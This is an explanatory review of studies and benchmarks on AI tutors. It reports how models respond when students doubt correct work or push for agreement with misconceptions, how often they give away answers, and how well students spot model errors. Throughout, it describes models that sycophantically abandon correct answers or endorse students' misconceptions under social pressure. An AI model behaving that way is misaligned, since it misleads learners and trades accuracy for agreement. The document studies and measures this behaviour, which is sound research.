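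| Model | Problems solved | Correct work confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.0% | 73.0% |
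| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon solved almost the same number of these problems, 191 and 190 out of 200. But when the student doubted correct work, Sol confirmed it in 156 of 200 cases (78%) and Argon in 197 (98.5%). Sol ran on medium reasoning effort and Argon on Google's default, but this probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because GPT-6 Astra also ran on medium effort and confirmed correct work 96.5% of the time.

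A model can get much better at confirming correct work that a student doubts while barely improving at solving problems. From Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, solution accuracy rose by three points and the share of correct work confirmed rose by 28 points.

Five of the models confirmed correct work more often than they solved the problems. This makes sense because checking a truss solution is easier than producing one. The model can add up the forces at each joint and check whether they balance. In these problems only one set of forces can balance the loads, so a solution that passes the check must be right.

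Most of the models confirmed correct solutions less often on the researchers' own problems than on the textbook ones. The gap was widest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which confirmed about 88% of correct solutions to textbook problems and 69% of those to the researchers' problems, although its solution accuracy on the two sets differed by no more than five points. Apostolakis and colleagues suggest that models may defend a solution more firmly when the problem is familiar from their training, but the researchers did not test this. If they are right, models are least likely to confirm a student's correct work when the student's own teacher wrote the problem.

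### Problems that a model had already solved

A model may reject correct work because it gives in to the student, or because it can't solve the problem and so can't check the work. The raw score for doubted work counts both as failures. Apostolakis and colleagues therefore also calculated how often each model failed to confirm a correct solution to a problem it had solved in the first run.

MiniMax-M3 failed to confirm correct work on 54 of the 200 problems (27%). It failed on 26 of the 130 problems it had solved (20%) and on 28 of the 70 it had not solved (40%). The raw score makes MiniMax-M3 look more sycophantic than it is, because many of its failures were on problems it had not solved.

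The solved-but-rejected figure ranged from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 50.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash, which failed to confirm correct solutions to 74 of the 148 problems it had solved. In 15 cases, GLM called the work correct but still named a wrong step, or gave no usable reply. Even if all 15 were on problems it had solved, it would still have rejected about 40% of the 148 solutions outright. The highest figure for a proprietary model was 25.5%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure must be between 18% and 23%, because it failed to solve only nine problems, and those can account for at most nine of its 44 failures to confirm correct work.

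These failures are the most worrying for a student, because the model could have reached the right answer if the student had just pasted in the question. Solution accuracy only partly predicts which models fail this way.

The figure does not completely remove the effect of ability, because each model attempted each problem only once. A model that can solve a problem two times out of three may have been lucky in the first run. All four runs for the thirteen models cost about $2,000, and the researchers did not repeat them.

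### Other reasons to reject correct work

A more serious gap is that no student asked a neutral question about correct work. Some models may tend to find fault with whatever a student shows them, and would have rejected some of this work even without pressure. GLM-5.3-Flash could be one of them, because it caught more than 90% of the real errors but confirmed less than half of the correct solutions. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this tendency from sycophancy. They could distinguish the two by showing each model the same correct solutions and asking only, "Is my work correct?"

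Evidence from real exams suggests that a neutral question would produce far fewer rejections. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a language model's feedback on students' answers in statistics exams. About 7% of the feedback contained errors, and the published percentages imply a rate of 2.6% for correct answers and 11% for incorrect ones. The subject and the model were different, so this is only a rough guide to what the models tested on truss problems would do.

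*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) did begin with a neutral question, in a small chemistry pilot using the free version of ChatGPT. One conversation was about correct laboratory results, and five were about results with a planted error. The student first asked the model to evaluate the results, then reported that a teaching assistant had said something was wrong. On the correct results, the model raised some speculative concerns but kept the right yield. On the flawed ones, it found three of the five errors at first and the other two after the student mentioned the teaching assistant.

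Six conversations are too few to estimate a rate, and the model might have found the last two errors on any second look. But the pilot is a reminder that a student's doubt is useful when the work is wrong. The ideal tutor checks again when a student objects and changes its verdict only if it finds an error. TrussTutor-Bench never has the student doubt flawed work, so it can't show whether the steadiest models would also revise a wrong verdict when the student objects.

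The truss student's message may not be pure pressure. The student reports that a professor and an answer key got a different result, which is evidence that something is wrong, and a human tutor would take it seriously. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) counts a model as deferential only if its support for a claim follows the user's view by more than any new evidence justifies, and it removes prompts that contain new evidence. The truss prompt might be excluded under that rule. Still, the professor's result is weak evidence compared with a complete solution that the model can check, so rejecting the correct solution is a mistake even if it isn't sycophancy.

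The Pander Score is 0 if a model's stated confidence does not depend on the user's view, and 20 if it moves about a fifth as far as the user's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7 when users discussed a claim and 18 when they gave the model a task that took the claim for granted. All 18 models in the study scored higher on tasks. "Where's the mistake?" is closer to a task than to a discussion, which may partly explain why the truss prompt works so well. Sol was one of the less deferential models by Pander Score, so a good score on general claims did not guarantee that it would stand by a student's correct physics.

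How a user words an objection can greatly affect whether a model gives in. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) varied the objections in another sycophancy benchmark and tested them on three small open-weight models. When the user named a specific answer instead of just objecting, the share of replies that followed the user rose by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. The truss student never says what the answer key gives. A student who wrote that the key gives 57.7 kN might persuade some models that otherwise would not give in, or might help others by giving them a number to disprove.

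Two other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond trusses and this one message. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025), whose design TrussTutor-Bench extends, gave five older OpenAI models about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, with and without a student's suggestion. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 15 points, and a correct one raised it by nearly as much, so the students who most needed help got the worst answers. *Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), a Princeton thesis, tested eleven models on school mathematics. When evaluating a student's reasoning, the models were most vulnerable to sycophancy if the student doubted correct reasoning.

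### When the student is wrong and wants agreement

Sycophancy can also leave a student's mistake uncorrected. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested this with EduFrameTrap, a benchmark built on 360 misconceptions in physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics, economics and computer science. A student states a misconception, the model responds, and the student then pushes for agreement. The benchmark scores only the model's reply to that push. The reply fails if it endorses the misconception or makes the correction unclear, but not merely for being tactful.

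Students pressure the model in one of three ways. Some cite advanced ideas that don't apply, such as relativity to defend a mistake about everyday motion. Some insist that their notes or teacher agree with them, and others beg the model not to say they are wrong. The table shows how often two models gave in.

| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced ideas that don't apply | 7.7% | 17.9% |
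| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two models have almost the same overall rate but different weaknesses. A benchmark that used only the plea would make Claude look twice as reliable as GPT-5.2, while one that used only the advanced ideas would make GPT-5.2 look more reliable. The ranking of the truss models might also change if the student only sounded upset and didn't mention the professor.

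How confident the student sounded made little difference, except with the misplaced advanced ideas. Claude gave in to those 27.0% of the time when the student was tentative and 12% to 14% of the time when the student was surer. Chemistry had the highest overall rate of giving in, 17.5%, and biology the lowest, 10.4%.

The overall rate of about 14% is probably too low. The two models being tested also judged each reply, and Kasneci and Kasneci settled the 530 cases where the judges disagreed, deciding that the model had given in on 520 of them. They also checked 98 replies on which the judges had agreed and found ten that both had wrongly passed. If the same error rate held for all the replies that both judges passed, the overall rate would be about 23%, though the sample of 98 makes this a rough estimate.

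TrussTutor-Bench avoids this difficulty by requiring the model to give a plain verdict that a program can check, but this also means the model can't express partial doubt. A tutor might find no error but ask what number the answer key gives, in case the student copied the load wrongly. TrussTutor-Bench would give that reply the same mark as a flat "your work is correct."

### Finding mistakes in tidy work

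All thirteen models were good at finding the planted errors. In the early-error run they averaged 97.4%, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored lowest at 91.4%. In the late-error run they averaged 95.7%, and scores ranged from 90.4% to 100%.

The models approved flawed work in only 27 of the 2,119 replies about early errors and 3 of the 676 about late ones. In most of the other failures, the model saw that something was wrong but named the wrong step. The models that confirmed correct work were not simply approving everything. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, confirmed 98.5% of the correct solutions and found every late error.

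However, the errors were in predictable places. The early error was always in step 1, and the late error was in step 2 in 49 of the 52 solutions. A model that always named step 1 would have failed nearly all of the late-error run, so the models were not just guessing. But the scores are no evidence that a model could find an error in the seventh step of ten. Some of the errors are easy to see. In the triangle, the faulty solution has one support pulling the truss down, although the load is midway between the two supports and both should push up.

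The work was also much neater than what students usually produce. It was typed and in a standard order, with a diagram for each part of the analysis and never more than one error. Apostolakis and colleagues therefore treat their detection scores as an upper bound. Two studies of real handwriting suggest that performance in practice could be well below it. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on pupils' handwritten and hand-drawn answers to maths problems. The models did worse on the work of pupils who needed more help, and worst on questions about the pupils' errors. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) used 1,334 handwritten university solutions to problems about electrical circuits, and found that models often misread the writing in ways the resulting grades did not reveal.

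A student who photographs a page of homework faces two risks that the truss scores don't measure. The model may misread a correct line and report an error in it, or it may misread an incorrect line as the correct one and fail to report the error. Students who trust their own ability to judge an AI's solution may not think to check how the model read their handwriting.

No one graded the explanations either. A model could correctly identify step 1 as the location of the mistake, but tell the student that the angle of a bar is wrong when the error is in the sign of a turning effect. The model would still get full marks, and the student would correct the wrong thing.

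## SafeTutors and TutorMoments: knowing when to help and when to hold back

A correct and clear explanation can still be the wrong reply. Suppose a student is solving 3x + 5 = 20 and asks whether x is 2. One tutor tells the student to put 2 into the equation. The student gets 11 instead of 20 and now knows how to check the next answer. Another tutor says that x is 5 and writes out the derivation. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) calls the second reply "correct, clear, and pedagogically harmful" because it leaves the student nothing to work out.

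An exact-match test would score the second tutor higher, since the first never states an answer. But the first reply is not always better for learning. A student who has never seen an equation rearranged could keep substituting numbers until they happened to try 5, and still not know how to solve the next equation.

### Eleven kinds of harm

SafeTutors, a benchmark by Hazra and colleagues, tests whether a model avoids harming a student's learning. It covers 11 kinds of harm in four rough groups.

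| Group | Kinds of harm | What the tutor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the student's thinking | Cognitive, metacognitive, behavioural, integrity | Solve the problem, check the work for the student, or write something the student can hand in |
| Poor support for knowledge | Epistemic, informational, reflective | State a rule without a reason, get the science wrong, or leave no room for doubt |
| Poor fit with the student or lesson | Motivational, developmental, instructional | Ignore the student's effort, explain at the wrong level, or lose sight of what the task should teach |
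| Unhealthy reliance | Pedagogical relationship | Discourage the student from questioning the tutor, take every decision, or encourage emotional attachment |

The researchers turned about 500 questions each in mathematics, physics and chemistry into requests that invite a particular harm. In one, a student says they get the basic idea of how to make the plastic PVC from vinyl chloride and asks for a list of steps without explanations. A tutor that gives only the steps fails the test, because the student may memorise a recipe without understanding the chemistry.

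The benchmark has 3,135 single-turn items and 2,820 multi-turn conversations of five to eight exchanges. In each conversation, a simulated student starts with an ordinary question, then pushes increasingly hard for help that wouldn't aid learning.

Hazra and colleagues tested ten older open-weight models (3.8 to 72 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Three judge models (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5) decide by majority vote whether a reply shows the harm that the item was meant to provoke. The harm rate is the share of replies with that harm. A conversation gets one verdict and counts as harmful if the harm occurs at any point.

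### Accurate models that still tutor badly

The single replies were usually clear, with average scores between 3.3 and 4.7 out of 5, but no model averaged more than 0.21 out of 5 for making the student do the reasoning. Two of the more reserved models gave away the answer or a key step only 14% to 16% of the time, though Qwen2.5 72B did so in 38% of its chemistry replies. Most harm rates were well above these figures, so a rule against revealing answers would not fix everything the judges objected to.

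GPT-5-mini shows that a model can be accurate and still tutor poorly. In conversations designed to draw out false or misleading science, it made such claims in 0% of cases in physics, 2% in chemistry and 6% in mathematics. But its metacognitive harm rate, which measures how often it failed to make students check and reflect on their own work, was between 91% and 96%.

### How much of the rise comes from the test

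Hazra and colleagues report that pedagogical failures rose from 17.7% in single replies to 77.8% in conversations. These figures cover only harm to the pedagogical relationship, such as making the student dependent on the tutor. The average across all 11 kinds of harm rose much less, by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics.

Part of the 60-point rise may come from counting a conversation as harmful after a single lapse. If each reply has a chance p of causing harm, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n is

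1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 17.7%, this gives 62% for five replies and 79% for eight. Repetition alone could therefore produce a rise nearly as large as the reported one, even if the model's tutoring did not get worse over the conversation.

The replies are probably not independent, though. The open-weight models had a cognitive harm rate of 74% for single replies in physics. Five independent replies would raise that to more than 99%, but the actual rate in conversations was 86%. Informational harm fell from 60.5% to 11.9%, which repetition cannot explain. The researchers suggest that the extra context helps models stay accurate.

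Another possible reason is that the two tests use different questions and instructions for the judges. The single-turn items are not the first turns of the conversations, so the benchmark doesn't track whether an exchange that starts well gets worse. For conversations, the judges' instructions begin with a broad question about whether the tutor failed to offer hints or ask open-ended questions.

The student's growing pressure probably matters too, but the published results don't show how much. To find out, the researchers could score each reply separately and repeat the conversations with a student who asks for help without pressing. For now, the rise is better evidence that models seldom get through a difficult conversation without a lapse than that their tutoring gets worse as the conversation continues.

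GPT-5-mini accounts for much of the smaller average rise. Its published scores, averaged over the 11 kinds, are about 34% for single replies and 75% for conversations, with little difference between subjects. The open-weight models scored 59% to 69% for single replies, depending on the subject, and 68% to 73% for conversations. A school that chose GPT-5-mini for its single-reply scores would have lost most of the expected advantage in conversations.

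The subjects differed most in epistemic harm, which includes stating rules without reasons or applying them too widely. In conversations, the average rate for the open-weight models was 26% in mathematics, 78% in physics and 82% in chemistry. This may be because a worked derivation in mathematics includes reasons, while a model can easily state a rule about reactions without giving any. But for single replies, the rate in mathematics was 68%, close to the rates in the other two subjects, though judging by the percentages it is based on only about 22 questions. Mathematics had the highest rate of metacognitive harm in conversations, at 92.8%.

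The judges also looked for signs that the simulated student was learning, and found few. We can learn little about the tutors from this, because the researchers appear to have generated the student's messages in advance, in which case a good explanation could not have changed what the student said next.

### Replaying a human tutor's decision

SafeTutors mostly penalises models for not waiting, whereas OpenAI's study mode lost marks on TutorBench partly because it waited. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, tests whether a model can tell which students need support and which are ready for harder thinking. Their benchmark, TutorMoments, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle and partners including the University of Washington, MIT and Stanford. It covers mathematics, not science, with American pupils in grades 2 to 7 (aged about 7 to 13).

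The researchers started with 462 transcripts of real online lessons given by human tutors. Experienced mathematics teachers read 122 of them and marked moments when the tutor chose, or should have chosen, between making a problem easier and asking more of the student. One teacher described a student who said they could do a new problem alone, and a tutor who led them through every step anyway. Several teachers commented on most moments, and the majority decided what each one called for. Where more than one teacher gave a view, they all agreed in 68% of cases on whether support was appropriate, and in 63% on whether a challenge was.

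Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) tests a language model by having it take over from a human tutor partway through a transcript. In one example, the tutor asks what 4/4 means, and the student only repeats "four fourths". The human tutor then states the rule that the same number over itself equals one, and asks for 2/2, 3/3 and 4/4. In the replay, the model takes over before the tutor states the rule, and another language model plays the student. The model tutor compares 4/4 to a pizza cut into four pieces, and later asks the student for 2/5 + 3/5. Each replay has three tutor messages and two student messages, so the researchers can compare different tutors from the same starting point.

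A judge model then describes what the tutor did and decides whether it supported the student, challenged the student or helped too much. Helping too much means taking over more of the thinking than the moment required. The benchmark reports three scores:

- the share of support moments in which the tutor gave support without helping too much
- the share of challenge moments in which it challenged the student without helping too much
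- the share of all moments in which it avoided helping too much

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 260 moments of each kind, with two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring. In the guided prompt, they explained the trade-off and told the model to support students who found the content hard and challenge those who had mastered the basics. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the plain prompt first, then the figure for the guided one.

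| Tutor | Supports when needed | Challenges when ready | Avoids helping too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% → 86% | 21% → 83% | 46% → 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% → 83% | 8% → 79% | 44% → 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% → 90% | 22% → 71% | 55% → 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% → 88% | 16% → 65% | 60% → 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% → 71% | 9% → 49% | 38% → 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% → 77% | 5% → 53% | 17% → 67% |
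| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% → 74% | 2% → 40% | 19% → 60% |
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | 50% |

With the plain prompt, the models mostly helped too much. GPT-5.5 did so in 83% of all moments and, judging by its scores, in at least 92% of the moments when the student was ready for a challenge. A student who types "be my tutor" into a chatbot is giving it something closer to the plain prompt than to the guided one.

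It is harder to tell how often models helped too little, because the published scores for support moments combine failures where the model did the work for the student with failures where it offered no support at all.

With the guided prompt, the models scored above the human tutors, but this doesn't mean they teach better. The human tutors had no such instructions, and the teachers had looked for moments when the tutoring could have gone better. Ai2 also warns that its scoring detects challenges less reliably than support.

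### Changing the amount of help or choosing the moment

A model could earn higher scores by challenging every student more, without judging who was ready. The scoring allows this, because a tutor can pass a support moment by giving both support and a challenge. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the mix of moves that each tutor made in the two kinds of moment. They sorted the moves into 13 categories, such as giving a hint or asking for a justification, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

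D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a))

Here P(a) is the share of the tutor's moves that belong to category a in one kind of moment, and Q(a) is the same share in the other kind. The divergence is zero if the tutor uses the same mix of moves in both, and grows as the two mixes become more different.

Human tutors scored about 0.18. GPT-5.5 scored 0.05 with the plain prompt, so it treated the two kinds of moment almost identically. Its score rose to about 0.12 with the guided prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from about 0.14 to more than 0.3. But Claude Opus 4.8 stayed near 0.18 with both prompts, even though the share of moments in which it suitably challenged students rose from 21% to 83%. Much of that increase may have come from challenging students more often in general.

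The guided models also relied heavily on one kind of challenge, asking students to justify an answer. Most did this about three to five times as often as the human tutors. The human tutors more often let the student work alone, which a chatbot rarely does because it replies to every message.

*Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between knowing how to teach and doing it. Models generally did well on written questions about teaching decisions, such as which misconception a student had, but did noticeably worse when they had to tutor over several exchanges.

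### What real students do with a hint

The simulated students in TutorMoments are easier to teach than real ones. In early trials, Zhang and colleagues noticed that the simulated students learned unnaturally well, even though the model playing them could see the original transcript. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) criticizes students simulated by prompting in general for the same reason, and adds that their errors look staged. A hint that works on a simulated student may not work on a real one.

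Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, compared more than 9,000 chats from four tutoring benchmarks and five real deployments. A judge model rated each exchange for how much scaffolding the tutor offered, from 1 for telling to 5 for a well-aimed question that leaves the thinking to the student. It also rated uptake, or how far the student followed the tutor's lead, from −1 to +1. The table shows the averages for one benchmark and four deployments.

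| Chats | Scaffolding offered | Student uptake |
|---|---|---|
| MathTutorBench: school maths benchmark | 3.97 | +0.80 |
| CoMTA: selected chats from Khan Academy maths | 4.05 | +0.68 |
| StemChat: university science and engineering | 2.86 | +0.30 |
| StudyChat: university computing, no scaffolding instructions | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat: university maths, no scaffolding instructions | 1.41 | −0.07 |

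StemChat is the closest of these to science tutoring. Its chatbot was instructed to guide students with hints, but some students ignored the hints and demanded the answer, and in one published chat the model eventually gave it. Uptake was only weakly correlated with the amount of scaffolding (0.20). The benchmarks do not prepare a tutor for students who refuse hints, because the students in them nearly always accept help.

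The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because in the benchmarks the tutor opens the conversation with a set problem, while in the deployments the student decides what to ask and when to leave. Low uptake is not always bad, either. In an example the researchers gave the judge, a chatbot asks a physics student whether they remember how to find one component of a gradient, a measure of how a quantity changes from place to place. The student instead asks for the general formula. This counts as −0.5 because the student has changed the direction of the conversation, but it is sensible for students to ask for what they know they are missing.

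Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing hints does not necessarily harm students' learning. A guiding question may help a student who has just run into difficulty but frustrate one who has been stuck for hours and needs a direct answer.

### The dispute over withholding answers

GPT-4o-mini rarely withholds help by default. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) classified 14,637 of its replies in StudyChat and found a complete solution in 55%, a detailed explanation in another 40%, and a hint in only 0.3%. The case for withholding is that a student who always gets a finished solution has little reason to attempt the problem, and may mistake following the solution for being able to produce it. In one school trial, an unrestricted chatbot reduced learning, and hint-based restrictions removed that loss.

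However, Lee and colleagues found that the average level of help added little to predictions of students' later exam scores. This does not show that solutions are harmless, because nearly all the students received a great deal of help, which left little variation to study, and the help was not randomly assigned.

The case against withholding answers is that questions only help students who can answer them. Repeatedly asking beginners what they think happens next will not teach them that a force has components. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) quotes a learner from an earlier study who wanted the tutor to answer because "my brain couldn't get the grasp of it". The review also describes pupils who went from doing the minimum to refusing when a tutor only asked questions, and a study in which half of 885 students switched off the restrictions when given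 the choice. A restricted tutor cannot keep students doing the work themselves if they move to an ordinary chatbot.

Two other studies describe the same irritation. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), 132 programming students rated four kinds of AI assistant. The one that asked guiding questions and could see the full context of their work got the lowest rating for helping them finish the task, 3.53. A direct assistant with the same context got 4.27. The ratings for helping them understand the task did not differ significantly. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a classroom trial in the United Kingdom, human tutors supervised a model's messages and often had to step in when it kept asking questions after a student had lost patience.

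But guiding questions need not be frustrating. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems. Some had a tutor that asked a series of questions after each attempt to help them correct their errors. These learners found the session less frustrating than those who only read explanations did, although it took nearly twice as long, and they did somewhat better on the later test. The tutor always waited for an attempt, so its questions were about work the learner had already done. The task was also short and narrow, and someone with an hour of homework left might resent the extra time.

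Hou and colleagues tried a compromise in which the tutor adjusts its help to what the learner does. Their tutor taught Python programming, but the method would also work for the student who calculated 20 joules for the sledge. The tutor would first ask which part of the pull moves the sledge forward, and point to the angle of the rope. If that didn't help, it would ask again with a hint, perhaps that a pull straight up does no work on level ground. Next it would offer a contrasting case, such as a horizontal rope, for which 20 joules would be correct. If the student were still stuck, it would say that the forward part of the force is 5 newtons and move on. Whenever the student used the help, the tutor would start again with the lightest help at the next difficulty.

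In a study of 131 adults who each used three tutors, this tutor frustrated learners less than one that only asked questions. It also revealed the full answer less often, in one in 16 sessions compared with one in six. A tutor with no planned way to give more help may reveal the whole answer when the learner insists.

Neither benchmark is well suited to scoring such a tutor. SafeTutors could count the whole conversation as harmful because the tutor supplied a key step, even though it had first tried three times to let the student find it. TutorMoments allows the tutor only three messages, so the replay would end just before the explanation. Neagu and colleagues recommend that future tests include information from outside the chat, such as the student's earlier attempts and time spent on the task. A judge could then tell a tutor that gives in too early from one that explains when the student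 needs it.

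## What students notice and what they learn: experiments with real learners

At the end of their statics course, 84.2% of the Boston University students agreed that they could judge whether an AI-written solution to a mechanics problem was correct. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) reports a survey of 52 physics students before a lesson on language models. In that survey, 79% agreed that models solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy, and 54% agreed that a model can accurately check their work for mistakes, for instance from a picture of their solution.

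Neither survey asked students to judge a real solution. Experiments that do ask this give very different results, depending on how much the students already know and whether anyone told them to look for mistakes.

### Spotting a wrong explanation

In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) gave 102 physics students at the University of Göttingen three questions about mechanics. The researchers labelled all four answers to each question as ChatGPT's, but they had written the one correct answer themselves. The three real ChatGPT answers were wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading.

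The hardest question was about scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water. If you stir the water and take out the spoon, the scraps gather in the middle. This happens because friction slows the water near the bottom, which creates a second flow that runs inwards along the bottom, up through the middle and down the sides. The inward flow carries the scraps to the middle. One of ChatGPT's answers was that stirring pushes the scraps up, that they sink again because they are denser than water, and that they come to rest in the middle through a "natural balancing of the currents". This explains why the scraps sink, but not why they end up in the middle.

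The students rated the language of this answer about as highly as that of the correct one, and its accuracy only slightly lower. On the two easier questions, they rated the correct answer clearly best, and those who thought they knew the topic well saw a larger difference than those who did not. Students also tended to rate answers they found well written as more accurate, which is partly reasonable because the correct answers were well written too.

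These students could compare four answers side by side, whereas someone using a chatbot normally sees one. In *Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), 27 students with a background in physics used ChatGPT on four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad. The researchers chose problems that ChatGPT could help with but could not solve directly. Students rated 47% of its replies as good, while physicists judged about 22% to be correct. The researchers report that students accepted 57% of the wrong replies, though this figure seems to leave out replies the students rated as neutral.

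Another 12 students used a search engine on the same problems and averaged 1.83 points out of 12, compared with 1.04 for the ChatGPT group. However, the researchers recruited the two groups separately, most of the search group took part online, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale. ChatGPT was also running on GPT-3.5, which was much worse at physics than current models.

Even keen students can miss errors in feedback on their own work. Maus, Kieser and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*, offered entrants to the German Physics Olympiad a feedback tool based on GPT-4o. Its instructions included an expert's outline of each solution. The 38 students who used it submitted 64 ratings, averaging 4.4 out of 5 for correctness. Two physics raters found errors in the feedback in 13 of the 64 cases (20%). In two of those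 13, the model rejected a correct approach because the student had placed the axes in an unusual way.

Only two students mentioned an error in their written comments. Comments were optional, so others may have noticed one and said nothing. But on the most popular problem, students who received faulty feedback rated its correctness at 4.0 on average, compared with 4.3 among those who received correct feedback. There were only nine ratings of faulty feedback, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

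### Engineering students who were told to judge

Students did much better in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026). In this study, 38 engineering students saw four multiple-choice questions about mechanics and electricity, each with an answer and a brief reason from GPT-5.1. Two of the answers were wrong. One was rejected by 36 students and the other by 34. GPT-5.1 had made the same two mistakes in most of 100 attempts, so asking it again would probably not have exposed them.

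The conditions made detection easier than it is in ordinary use. All of the students had taken or were taking a relevant course, the survey asked them directly whether each solution was correct, and half of the solutions were wrong. Even so, the result shows that students do not believe whatever a model writes. There is also some reason to doubt students' estimates of this skill, because those who felt more confident about detecting AI errors tended to do slightly worse, though this could be chance. Students who used AI more often did clearly worse.

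The students were worse at recognising correct answers. Four of the 38 rejected one correct answer and 12 rejected the other, an average of 21%. Such errors matter more as models improve. If students judged 1,000 replies from a model that is right 95% of the time, and made mistakes at the same rates as in this study, they would reject 46 of the 50 wrong replies but also 200 of the 950 correct ones. About four out of five of their objections would be mistaken, so a model that changed its answer whenever a student objected would mostly replace right answers with wrong ones.

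Students may also hesitate to accept a correct solution because they can't follow it. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), 20 students read solutions that two researchers had verified as correct. None accepted the solution as valid after a first reading. Twelve hesitated because they had trouble following the mathematics from one step to the next, not because they thought they had found a particular error. This suggests that the explanations left out something they needed.

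### When a beginner misses the error

The lowest detection rate was among people learning a subject with a chatbot that made mistakes. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, used it as they wished while working through practice problems, and they also had an online textbook and a search engine. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus for using it.

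According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a university press release about the study, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the affected practice problems right, while those whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% of them right. Some of the difference may be due to learners copying the chatbot's mistakes into their answers without necessarily believing them for long. But Li and colleagues found that undetected errors harmed learning and made participants less confident in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the result.

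The participants' explanations show why a textbook and a search engine helped so little. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner often knows too little to notice a conflict. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Accuracy fell more among women and among participants who knew less about statistics. Non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors.

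These results suggest that the Boston students' confidence may have been justified by the end of the semester. They had studied trusses for months by then, and many of them may have been as good at rejecting wrong answers as the engineering students who judged GPT-5.1. But 37% of the class were already using models for the course at least weekly at the start of the semester, when they were beginners and could have learned something false.

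People can sometimes learn even when the feedback they get is wrong. *When LLMs Hallucinate* compared mathematics learners who received correct feedback, feedback that was wrong half of the time, feedback that was always wrong, or no feedback. Those whose feedback was always wrong improved from the first test to the second, and by more than those who got none. They were also more confused and spent longer on the task. They may have noticed something was wrong and worked it out for themselves, since learners rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at this. However, the study did not report a significant gain for feedback that was wrong half of the time, which is hard to explain if errors generally prompt useful thought.

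Sycophancy also affects what learners believe. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot moved more of its users' wrong beliefs towards neutral or correct ones.

### Making errors easier to see

Length is one reason a wrong explanation can be convincing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were less confident in an answer when the explanation included the words "I am not sure".

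In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested shorter replies and expressions of uncertainty. Learners were better at detecting logical errors when the chatbot was less wordy, but they did not consult other sources more often. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, learners could not use the warning to tell which replies were wrong. They adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed.

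The finding about length complicates TutorBench's scoring, because OpenAI's study mode lost marks there partly for being concise. Students may be more likely to notice a mistake in a concise reply, even if it scores lower.

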